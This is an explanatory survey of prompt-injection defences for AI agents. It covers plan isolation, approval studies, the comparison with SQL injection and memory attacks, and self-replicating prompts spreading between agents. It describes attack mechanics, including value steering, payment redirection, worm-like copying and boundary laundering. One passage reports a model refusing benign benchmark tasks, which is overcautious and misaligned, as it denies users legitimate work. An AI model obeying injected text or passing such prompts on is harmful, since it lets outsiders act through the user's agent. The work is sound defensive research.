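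Zingrillo and colleagues also tested how many of 361 computer tasks the agent could complete within five attempts.

| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 added as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The setup in the top row showed a gain, but it also used a much stronger planner. When the same model did all the work, COBRA lowered the completion rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. The websites in this test had no approved descriptions, so these completion rates were measured under the looser form of protection that let the same-site attacks through in WASP. Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues built a program that drafts them, and it found every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks.

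Some values never reach the point where COBRA checks them. A shop's checkout request may contain only item numbers, so COBRA would have to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement could imitate it. COBRA also can't check what a compromised server does after receiving a normal request, or actions that use neither web requests nor its supported tool calls, such as a desktop program writing to disk. For the schedule email, it could restrict the recipient to John Doe but couldn't verify the meeting times.

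### When the steps are in the untrusted text

Some requests don't allow a fixed plan. If the user says, "Do whatever the three o'clock invitation asks me to prepare," the planner can't choose the steps without reading the invitation, which an outsider may have written. Foerster and colleagues accept this as a fundamental limit of separating planning from untrusted data.

They also argue that many tasks depend on such data less than they seem to. A planner that can't see a website can still predict that it may have a search box. The schedule assistant could prepare branches for the most likely requests in an invitation, such as sending a document or booking a room.

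But every extra branch gives an attacker another possible outcome to aim for. The computer-use plans had an average of 24 branches that depended on answers from quarantined models. If each were a yes-or-no choice that the program reached once, untrusted content could influence the program by up to 24 bits, compared with one bit for a single question such as whether an email requests a meeting.

Foerster and colleagues ran into a related problem when they adapted FIDES, in which the planner chooses one step at a time. They had to let the planner read yes-or-no answers about the screen. Enough answers could reveal everything on the screen to the planner, so they capped the number of calls and the number of times the planner could reuse one value.

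If the invitation contains a request that no branch of the plan covers, the assistant has to stop, ask the user, or let the planner read the text. If the planner reads it, the attacker only needs to write a believable agenda item.

### What a person approves

Many developers leave the remaining risk to the user. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent ran.

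The approval screen for the schedule email might show John Doe's address and the full draft. The user would probably notice a wrong address but may not remember whether the budget meeting is at two or three. If the user approves the exact message rather than any use of the email tool, the agent will send what the user saw, but this doesn't help the user notice a false time. An attack is likely to get through if it looks like what the user expected.

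The largest study of how well people review these requests comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most approval prompts in its coding agent with an automated check. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

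The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the study covered only computer commands. The decline over a session is still believable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also found, through interviews and a survey of software practitioners, that time and fatigue affected how closely people monitored an agent.

Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% alone proves little, because most actions are harmless. People may also reject plans for reasons other than safety, but they do seem to read them. This favours designs that can show the user a complete plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, although approving a plan doesn't determine the values the agent will fill in later.

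More information helps a reviewer detect an attack, according to Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injected note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into the attachment. The final request names a permitted tool and the right auditor, so it looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

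Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions with four approval screens. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
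| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused about one safe request in seven. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers, since attacks are rare in ordinary work and people have less reason to look for them.

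Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether letting users write rules in advance avoids these errors. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked, without any injection. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

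The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action separately. The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still had to make most decisions themselves. In this group, 148 overreaching actions (about 60%) went ahead, and members had personally approved 133 of them.

### Do these channels bring recognition back?

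Arguably, isolation has only postponed the judgement of content. Redundant vision models and human approvers still judge content, so they are recognition-based defences. Anthropic's automated check is another, a classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, though that figure may not hold against attackers who adapt. A policy that forbids offensive comments has the same weakness, because someone or something has to decide what is offensive.

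But the argument doesn't apply to every rule about values. "Send only to an address the user typed" and "pay no more than $50" are fixed before the untrusted text arrives, so its wording can't change them. Yan's participants had a similar option. A "never" rule is isolation, while an "ask" rule relies on a person to judge the content.

The critic is therefore right about the parts of an action that no advance rule can settle, such as whether a meeting time is true or a cookie notice is genuine. Attackers can improve their attacks on these parts by trial and error. An advertiser could try several fake notices, count how many agents each one brings to a website, and keep the most effective. Better detection of planted instructions wouldn't remove this pressure, because a fake notice doesn't have to contain any.

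### How much harm can a wrong value do?

Defenders of isolation can reply that the plan still limits the damage. Foerster and colleagues compare what different attacks on a computer-use agent would require. Sending the agent to the wrong website, or making its task fail, takes one misleading answer from the vision model. Redirecting a payment is harder. The user's task must include a payment, the agent must be logged in, and the attacker must consistently falsify at least two answers, such as the recipient and the location of the confirmation button. The attacker cannot add actions to the plan, so stealing data requires a plan that already reads something and sends something.

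Fixing the plan is a good defence for many tasks. An attacker who wanted access to the user's inbox may now only be able to get a misleading email sent to John Doe.

Fixing the plan is a much weaker defence when a permitted action can do serious harm with the wrong value. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's invoice from their inbox. The plan correctly contains one payment, but if the account number comes from a fraudulent email, the attacker gets the money. If the amount also comes from that email, the loss may be limited only by the balance of the account. A cap of $200 per payment would limit the loss to $2,400 over a year of monthly invoices, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from changing the recipient and receiving the whole payment, even when the amount is correct.

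An agent with a payment tool may also be easier to exploit than one that uses a screen, since a single false argument can be enough. When the attacker in STEER-Bench changed only a value in an otherwise permitted request, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against the fixed-plan design without COBRA's limits. Email assistants routinely both read and send data, as the schedule assistant does in two steps, although Foerster and colleagues consider plans that do both uncommon.

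The safest source for a payment's recipient and amount is the user or a list of payees that outsiders can't edit. COBRA helps here by asking the user for a value at the planning stage, before the agent has read any untrusted content for the task, instead of having the user judge a value that the agent proposes. The protection fails if the user copies the account number from the fraudulent invoice.

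## Did separating code from data end earlier arms races?

Attackers were using text or numbers from outside to take control of databases and servers long before language models existed. Programmers responded by separating a program's instructions from its data. This works in databases wherever developers use it, but in computer memory attackers found a way round each new form of separation. Research on drugs and vaccines helps explain why some defences last much longer than others.

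### SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, exploits programs that build a query by joining a visitor's text to the developer's. A bank's program might look up a balance like this, with the visitor's name between the quotation marks:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
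```

OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, gives the example of a visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` instead of a name. The query becomes:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every customer, and the database returns every balance.

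One response is to clean the input. A program can reject text that contains suspicious words, which is recognition. It can also escape the text, which means marking each quotation mark so that the database reads it as an ordinary character. Escaping is closer to isolation, because perfect escaping would work on any text. But the escaping routine and the database have to interpret every character in the same way. Input cleaning is brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass, as CISA and the FBI warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

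Even a database's own developers can get escaping wrong. Rapid7 (2025), a security company, found that text could still inject commands after passing through the escaping routines supplied with PostgreSQL, a widely used database, because the routines mishandled certain invalid characters. Every supported version needed a fix, although the conditions for an attack were narrow. The main form also required a program to pass the escaped text to PostgreSQL's interactive command tool, according to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094*.

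A parameterised query avoids the problem. The developer writes the whole query first, with a placeholder for the value:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program then sends the visitor's text separately. If the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with exactly that name and presumably finds none. Rewording the text doesn't help, because the developer has already fixed what the query does. MySQL, another database, has offered this feature since 2004.

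A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, column name or sort order. If a visitor has to choose one of these, OWASP recommends that the software check the choice against a fixed list. A developer who pastes the visitor's text into the query instead makes injection possible again.

Parameterised queries also don't stop a visitor from changing the account number in an ordinary request to somebody else's. The query runs exactly as the developer wrote it, and the visitor sees the other person's account unless the program checks who may see it.

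### Why SQL injection persists

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in December 2025 that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. But MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws, ranked it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third the year before. MITRE based the ranking on 39,080 vulnerability records.

Both accounts could be right. The records cover many kinds of software, so flaws in little-known products can keep the count high even if most large websites are safe. MITRE also counts only four SQL injection flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with 20 for a similar attack on operating-system commands. Even so, CISA and the FBI issued their warning after attackers used SQL injection in a single file-transfer product to harm thousands of organisations.

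SQL injection persists mainly because developers don't use parameterised queries everywhere. A large program may contain hundreds of queries, and an attacker needs only one that a developer built by joining user input to the query text. CISA and the FBI therefore want software makers to make parameterised queries the default in their development tools and to check for them whenever code changes.

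Some attackers may also have moved to flaws that parameterised queries don't address. "Missing authorization", in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to do what they request, rose from ninth to fourth in MITRE's ranking. This is only weak evidence that attackers moved, because a category can rise when others fall, and the ranking doesn't show what attackers were trying to do.

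### Memory corruption

Programs written in languages such as C can contain errors that let an outsider write past the end of the space reserved for input and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) divides the traditional attack into two tasks. The attacker has to divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something useful to them. A single malicious input could achieve both. It contained the attacker's machine code, and it replaced a return address, the stored location where the processor continues when a function ends, with the address of that code.

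Defenders responded by making each region of memory writable or executable, but never both. Input has to go into writable memory, so the processor won't run it as code, whatever it contains. This form of isolation became widespread once AMD and Intel supported it in their processors and Microsoft added it to Windows.

Attackers then stopped supplying code and diverted the processor to code already in memory. They mostly used the standard C library, which nearly every program on Unix systems loads. Defenders considered this a weaker attack because the attacker could only call one whole function after another, and developers could remove the most dangerous functions from the library.

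Shacham showed that neither limit held. He used snippets of two or three instructions, each ending in a return instruction, and chained them by placing a series of addresses in memory. Many of these snippets were in the library by accident. Instructions for Intel's x86 processors vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts one byte late reads different instructions, much as "address" contains "dress". One version of the library contained thousands of useful snippets. Shacham built enough operations from them to carry out any computation, which made the attack as powerful as injecting new code.

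Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005), had already proposed a defence that restricts such diversions. Software works out in advance which jumps a program can legitimately make, then checks the jumps as the program runs. They argued that the guarantee can be formally proved to hold, even against powerful attackers. But control-flow integrity doesn't stop an attacker from overwriting memory, and techniques that do were generally considered to slow programs down too much.

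An attacker can therefore change a program's data without changing the sequence of steps it runs. One file server briefly takes on administrator privileges to open a connection, then switches back to the privileges of the user, whose identification number is stored in memory. If an attacker overwrites that number with 0, the administrator's number, the server still runs every step in the correct order but keeps administrator privileges.

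Hu, Shinde and colleagues, in *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), showed that data attacks can go far beyond changing one number. Their method needs two things in the vulnerable program:

- ordinary operations, such as copying or adding numbers, whose inputs the attacker can overwrite
- a loop that repeats those operations and that the attacker can keep running.

On each pass through the loop, the attacker sends input that determines which numbers the server copies or adds and where it puts the results. Over many passes, the server's own code carries out the attacker's computation without making a forbidden jump.

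Hu and colleagues found the operations needed for arbitrary computation in eight of the nine programs they examined, and confirmed for two of them that an attacker could carry it out. They also built three complete attacks, partly by hand. One changed the permissions on read-only memory to bypass a version of control-flow integrity. A defence against diverted control flow may therefore itself depend on data that an attacker can corrupt.

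These defences made attacks harder, because chaining fragments of somebody else's program takes more skill than supplying code. But each defence blocked one way of exploiting an overwrite and left the underlying error in place, so attackers could look for another way to exploit it. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) concluded that real attacks could defeat every widely deployed protection of the time. Writing outside the permitted memory still came fifth in MITRE's 2025 ranking, with 12 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

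A parameterised query is different because it prevents the visitor's text from affecting the query's structure. The attack depends on that influence, so a cleverer text has nothing to exploit there.

### Drugs and vaccines

Bacteria and viruses evolve resistance to most drugs but rarely to vaccines. Six years after penicillin arrived, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to it, while most human vaccines have kept working for decades. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) gives two main reasons.

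The first is timing. Patients usually take a drug after they fall ill, when the pathogen has already multiplied enormously and produced many mutants. A vaccine prepares the body in advance, so the pathogen has less chance to multiply or spread. In one experiment on monkeys, vaccination reduced the amount of measles virus at least a thousandfold.

Vaccines also usually prompt the immune system to attack many sites at once, whereas a drug often interferes with one step in a pathogen's chemistry. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person may have about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin. Doctors get a similar benefit when they combine several drugs against HIV or tuberculosis.

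A simple calculation shows why both reasons matter. Suppose an infection produces N copies of a pathogen, and each copy has a probability μ of carrying a mutation that defeats one target. If escape requires k such mutations in the same copy, and they occur independently, the expected number of copies that escape is

N × μᵏ

The table uses invented figures, with μ equal to one in a million.

| Copies in the infection | One change needed | Two changes needed |
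|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.000001 |

The calculation assumes that one change is useless without the other. If a copy with a single change survives longer and spreads, its descendants can acquire the second change later, and escape becomes much more likely. This is another advantage of acting early, because partial resistance helps little when a vaccine clears the pathogen before it can spread.

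The exceptions fit this explanation fairly well. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept the birds healthy but let the virus multiply and spread, and it evolved to undermine two generations of the vaccines. The hepatitis B vaccine relies almost entirely on one site made of nine amino acids, and any one of several mutations is enough to escape it. A vaccine for farmed fish targeted many sites on the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri*, but one mutation could defeat many of its effects at once. The number of targets therefore matters less than the number of independent changes a pathogen needs to escape.

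The evidence is inconclusive because vaccines may have succeeded mainly against pathogens that were unlikely to evolve around them. Influenza changes so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. Kennedy and Read acknowledge this possible bias but suggest that timing and multiple targets could also explain the vaccines' success.

For prompt injection, this suggests counting the independent changes an attack needs rather than the layers of defence. An attacker may need only one change of wording to get past three detectors that share a weakness. Redirecting a payment on a computer screen may require two false answers from a vision model, but these aren't independent obstacles if one fake page can produce both.

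The biological formula also overstates the protection, because attackers can deliberately change several things instead of waiting for random mutations. Like pathogens, they still benefit from feedback on partial success. An attacker who can see a detector's confidence score can improve a text step by step, while one who sees only "blocked" has to get everything right before learning that any of it worked.

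### Closing one route

Kennedy and Read distinguish resistance from serotype replacement, in which a vaccine keeps suppressing the strains it targets while other strains become more common.

In software, separating code from data can close one route completely while attackers turn to routes it doesn't cover. A parameterised query stops a visitor's text from rewriting the query, even if the visitor edits an account number. Non-executable memory still stopped injected code from running when Shacham reused existing code instead.

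How much the separation helps depends on what attackers can still do through the remaining routes. A visitor who edits an account number may see one other customer's balance, and an ordinary permission check can prevent that. Attackers with the skill to use Shacham's method could still do everything they had been able to do before the first route was closed.

### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

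David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. A database has separate roles for instructions and data that a developer can enforce, but a language model does not. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the traditional name for a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Suppose a recruiter's assistant scores job applications and can approve them for interview. An applicant without that authority could hide an instruction in their CV telling the assistant to approve it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". He says a language model may be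 the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

This is a strong argument against relying on delimiters, training or detectors alone. It would be weaker against isolation, which puts the boundary in ordinary software outside the model. In CaMeL, for example, the planner writes `send_email(to=address)` before the system reads any notes. `address` works much like the question mark in a parameterised query, so no text in the notes can turn that line into a different command.

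David C doesn't deny this. He recommends ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and cites research on isolation designs as a way to impose those limits. He also endorses the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. His argument is therefore compatible with the case for isolation.

But the comparison between an isolated agent and a parameterised query breaks down in several places.

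| Parameterised query | Isolated agent | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| A developer writes the query in advance | A planner model writes a plan for each request | Nobody may have tested the plan before it runs |
| The database treats the value only as data | A quarantined model reads the text and may obey it | An instruction in the text can change the value |
| A fixed list handles choices such as sort order | Branches written in advance handle choices that depend on outside text | Many more agent tasks depend on such choices |

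The second difference is the most important. If a visitor's text contains a command, the database only stores it or compares it with other text. But a command in the meeting notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

An isolated agent resembles a C program with control-flow integrity. In both, the defence limits execution to permitted steps but leaves the underlying weakness, which is a confusable model in the agent and a memory error in the C program. Branch steering, in which false content on a screen leads an agent down a permitted path, corresponds to an attack on the C program that changes only its data.

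The resemblance is limited. The attackers Hu and colleagues describe could overwrite stored values unrelated to their input, and use a loop to build new computations from them. Text in a calendar entry can't overwrite an address the user typed, and a plan with two calls and no loop gives an attacker very little to build with. Long plans with many branches and repeated readings of a screen offer more.

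Agent developers also have an advantage that C programmers lacked. Capability tags let software reject an account number that came from an email, even when the payment is in the plan.

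## What does each kind of defence do to a prompt that copies itself between agents?

An attacker has to deliver an ordinary injection to every target, but may need to plant a self-replicating prompt only once, because it makes an agent pass a copy to other agents, which may do the same. If the copies vary and some spread more than others, selection could then occur without anyone choosing which texts to reuse.

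A filter that stops four attacks in five won't stop an attacker who keeps trying, but it may be enough to make a self-replicating prompt die out. Isolation has an extra weakness against self-replicating prompts, because an isolated agent can ignore an instruction and still pass it on to an agent that obeys it.

### The steps of replication

Suppose John Doe, who receives the schedule email, also has an assistant that reads his messages. An outsider's calendar invitation contains an instruction that asks for a copy of itself in the next email. It spreads if four things happen:

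1. The text reaches the user's assistant through the calendar.
2. The assistant reproduces the text in an output, in this case the schedule email.
3. The email reaches John Doe's assistant.
4. John Doe's assistant obeys the text and puts a copy in a message of its own.

Recognition and isolation act on these steps in different ways.

| Step | Recognition | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| The text reaches an agent | A detector may block it | The planner never reads it, but the quarantined model may |
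| The agent reproduces it | Training may make the model ignore the instruction | The text can't add an email to the plan, but a planned email may contain it |
| The output reaches another agent | A detector may block the message | A policy may forbid sending untrusted text to that recipient |
| The next agent obeys | Depends on the wording | The text can't add actions if the next agent is isolated too |

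Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, which *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025) describes as the average number of new cases that one infectious individual causes when everyone else is susceptible. An epidemic spreads only if this number exceeds 1. For a self-replicating prompt, the reproduction number is the average number of new agents that one affected agent passes the text to.

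### Experiments since 2024

A worm is a program that copies itself across a network. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented Morris II, a worm named after the internet worm of 1988. It spread between email assistants that they had written and ran on their own machines.

In one version, the assistant stores old emails and looks up relevant ones when it drafts a reply. If it finds the infected email, the model copies the prompt into the reply. Cohen and colleagues call this spread passive, because the prompt doesn't spread until another email arrives. In the active version, the infected email influences the model's decision about how to handle it, and the assistant forwards it immediately.

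A fixed plan would prevent the active version unless the plan had a branch for forwarding emails. It wouldn't by itself prevent the passive version, because replying is already part of the assistant's job and the copy travels inside the reply.

A later version of the study used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five messages the assistant generated compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

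Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied agents that work on a request one after another, such as a document reader followed by an editor and a writer. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an injection that didn't copy itself had difficulty getting past the second agent, while a self-replicating one could get further. When more than three agents shared all their messages, however, the non-replicating injection was better at stealing data, probably because the self-replicating one required each agent to copy the text as well as do its part of the theft.

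Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs. The self-copying prompt spread from one compromised agent to all the others in about five turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put a doctored image, rather than text, in the memory of one agent in a simulation of a million. Nearly all the agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds of paired conversations. The number of infected agents grows exponentially at first, so a larger population adds little protection. Gu and colleagues calculate that if infection were certain and agents never recovered, reaching a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds.

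More recent experiments have used agent software that people run in practice. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps files between sessions and talks to other agents in shared channels. They ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network with five models. In 63% of the trials, the target agent stored the planted text, carried out its instructions after a restart and passed it on. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report that a self-copying prompt spread over three hops between different agent frameworks, also in controlled tests.

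*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, in which an AI agent breaks into computers and installs copies of itself. A self-replicating prompt instead spreads through models that belong to its victims.

### What recognition rewards in a copy

An ordinary injection has to get past a detector and then work. A self-replicating prompt also has to arrive in usable form after another agent has processed it, so its reproduction number is roughly:

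agents contacted × chance that a usable copy arrives × chance of passing × chance of working once it has passed

A recognition defence lowers the last two factors, but rewording the prompt can raise them again. Lee and Tiwari tested a defence called marking, which inserts a symbol to distinguish the user's text from text written by agents. It initially stopped every attack, but after they revised the attack to counter the symbol, 76% of attempts succeeded.

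Lee and Tiwari also tried putting the sending agent's name in front of each message. The name's effect depends on how the model interprets it, and no software enforces anything based on it, so it isn't a capability tag. Alone, it reduced the success rate by only 5%. Combined with marking, it stopped every attack, and combined with an instruction never to modify the user's instructions, it reduced the success rate to 3%. They wrote their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

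The chance that a usable copy arrives depends on how it travels. Zhang and colleagues compared three routes over chains of up to five hops.

| Route | Average chain length | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Add-on package | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Text that each agent writes out again | 3.0 hops | 74% |

A web page or package stays the same however many agents pass on the link, but the wording of a prompt drifts when models write it out. Orders became suggestions and precise directions became vague, so later copies were less effective. The drift also makes copies harder to detect by searching for an exact phrase.

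Zha and Wang built a search program to overcome this loss. One model proposes texts, another imitates the summarising and rewording that agents do, and a third judges whether the result would still persist, spread and have its intended effect. This amounts to laboratory selection for texts that survive summarising. Zha and Wang have withheld the texts and many of their measurements while the developers of the affected software work on fixes.

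Agents' memory can impose another selection pressure, which favours text that is rated important rather than text that evades a detector. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, each agent retrieved only its three highest-ranked memories, and a model rated how important each memory was. GPT-4o gave the self-replicating text an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, and the text died out within a few turns. A version that also influenced the rating scored 10 and spread to every agent.

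A defence that recognises harmful actions may do little to stop a prompt from spreading. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.5 often refused to run suspicious commands after a restart. It carried out the planted instructions in 48% of trials but passed on the text in 55%. Some agents were therefore what the researchers call asymptomatic carriers, which did no visible harm but still infected others.

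### When an isolated agent carries the text

Isolated agents can also pass the prompt on. If software pastes the calendar entries into the schedule email, the planted text reaches John Doe's assistant in full, however it is worded, even though no model in the user's assistant obeyed it.

If a quarantined model writes the schedule, the prompt's wording can again affect whether it spreads, because the model might drop the instruction as irrelevant or obey it and include a copy. An assistant that passes on the text without obeying it is like the chickens vaccinated against Marek's disease, which stayed healthy while they spread the virus.

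Capability tags, which record where each value came from, can stop the copy if a policy uses them. CaMeL would tag the body of the email as coming from the calendar, and a policy could forbid sending untrusted text to anyone. But that policy would also block every legitimate schedule, since the real entries come from the same calendar. A policy that checks only the recipient's address lets the copy through.

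Tags can also protect the recipient if both assistants belong to a system that preserves the tags, because John Doe's planner then never reads the body. Ordinary email carries no tags, so an assistant in another company has to label all incoming email as untrusted. If it does, losing the original tag doesn't affect which actions it chooses. But if it treats email from a colleague as trusted, the copy gains authority because the user's assistant forwarded it.

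Another option is to check the format of the output. If the schedule assistant could send John Doe only the times when the user is busy, a copy of the prompt would not fit in the message, but he would no longer learn what the meetings are about.

Stored files need similar protection, because an agent may save an attacker's text in one session and obey it in the next. Zha and Wang describe this as an untrusted write, a read that exposes the text to the model, and then a high-risk action. Their defence labels what the agent saves, restricts when a model may read it again, and removes dangerous tools after the agent reads outside content. They prove that if the system enforces these rules and the labels persist, no attacker's text can complete this sequence through saved files, across any number of agents. Zhang and colleagues also report that OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts the agent's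 tools, stopped their attack completely.

### Connecting several isolated agents

A system may not be isolated as a whole even if every agent in it is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with systems in which every agent runs CaMeL. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and calls the other agents as if they were tools. Each called agent treats the orchestrator as its user.

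In their example, the user asks the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the applications, one of which contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator's planner never sees the applications, but its program inserts the summary into a request for a notification agent to send it. The notification agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, including the planted instruction, and adds the extra email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another.

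Running CaMeL in each agent still helps against other attacks. In one published attack, text in a public database makes the database agent open a private database. The attack failed against this setup in all five trials because the text couldn't change that agent's own plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result about any system of this kind with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data. If the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result to another agent, some user request will let untrusted data influence the system's plan. The proof shows only that such a request exists, so many everyday requests may still be safe.

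Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two separate channels. In the schedule example, ordinary CaMeL would allow the orchestrator to write:

```
email_agent(f"Send this to John Doe: {schedule}")
```

Multi-CaMeL requires something like this instead:

```
email_agent(
    message="Send the schedule to John Doe.",
    variables={"schedule": schedule}
)
```

The email agent's planner reads only `message`. Its program can retrieve the schedule while running, but the planner doesn't see the contents. The interpreter rejects any `message` that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the tags on everything in `variables`. A self-replicating prompt could therefore travel through the system as data without changing any agent's plan, but it could still reach an unprotected agent through the final email.

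To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. For example, an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent share the office tasks. The benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, which gave 949 attack cases for each model and defence. The table also gives the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

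| Model | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL in each agent | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
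| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% corresponds to about nine successes in 4,745 cases, all caused by boundary laundering. The evidence that multi-CaMeL is better than ordinary CaMeL therefore comes from only those few cases. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so its results can't be used to judge how well either version of CaMeL works. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not test prompts that copy themselves.

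They call the further drop in performance from multi-CaMeL modest. That is fair for their other benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which agents help manage industrial equipment. On its 112 tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the average completion rate by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. On MultiAgentDojo, the further drop was 8.7 points on average, and 15.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was only one point with Claude Fable 5, but that model's scores are hard to interpret because it often refused tasks that contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

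Most failed tasks needed an action that an agent could identify only after seeing some data. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The orchestrator's fixed program then continued without detecting the change.

The guarantee has several limits:

- **Structure.** It covers systems shaped like a tree, in which each agent answers to one parent. Agents that write to each other freely, share a memory or pass messages in a circle are not covered, and self-replicating prompts are most likely to spread among agents like these.
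- **Values.** Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies on arguments, so they didn't test whether an attacker could corrupt a recipient or an amount. Untrusted data can also still choose between planned branches.
- **Tracking.** Multi-CaMeL inherits CaMeL's gap with branches that the program doesn't take, so its interpreter could accept a `message` that it ought to reject.

Less strict structural changes can also help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system, and four architectural defences together cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The problem is probably common, since *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that 10 of 15 academic designs for AI trading systems pass free text between agents.

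That study also points to a kind of spread that doesn't involve copying. If an injection makes one agent sell shares, the price may fall and other agents may sell in response. Finding and disconnecting compromised agents doesn't prevent this, because the agents that respond to the price are not compromised.

### How many agents need protection?

The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose a self-replicating prompt has a reproduction number of 3 when no agent has a defence. If every agent uses a filter that passes 20% of copies, the number falls to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the prompt dies out. But a variant that passes 50% of the time has a reproduction number of 1.5, so it spreads. Any variant that passes more than one third of the time will spread, because its reproduction number is above 1.

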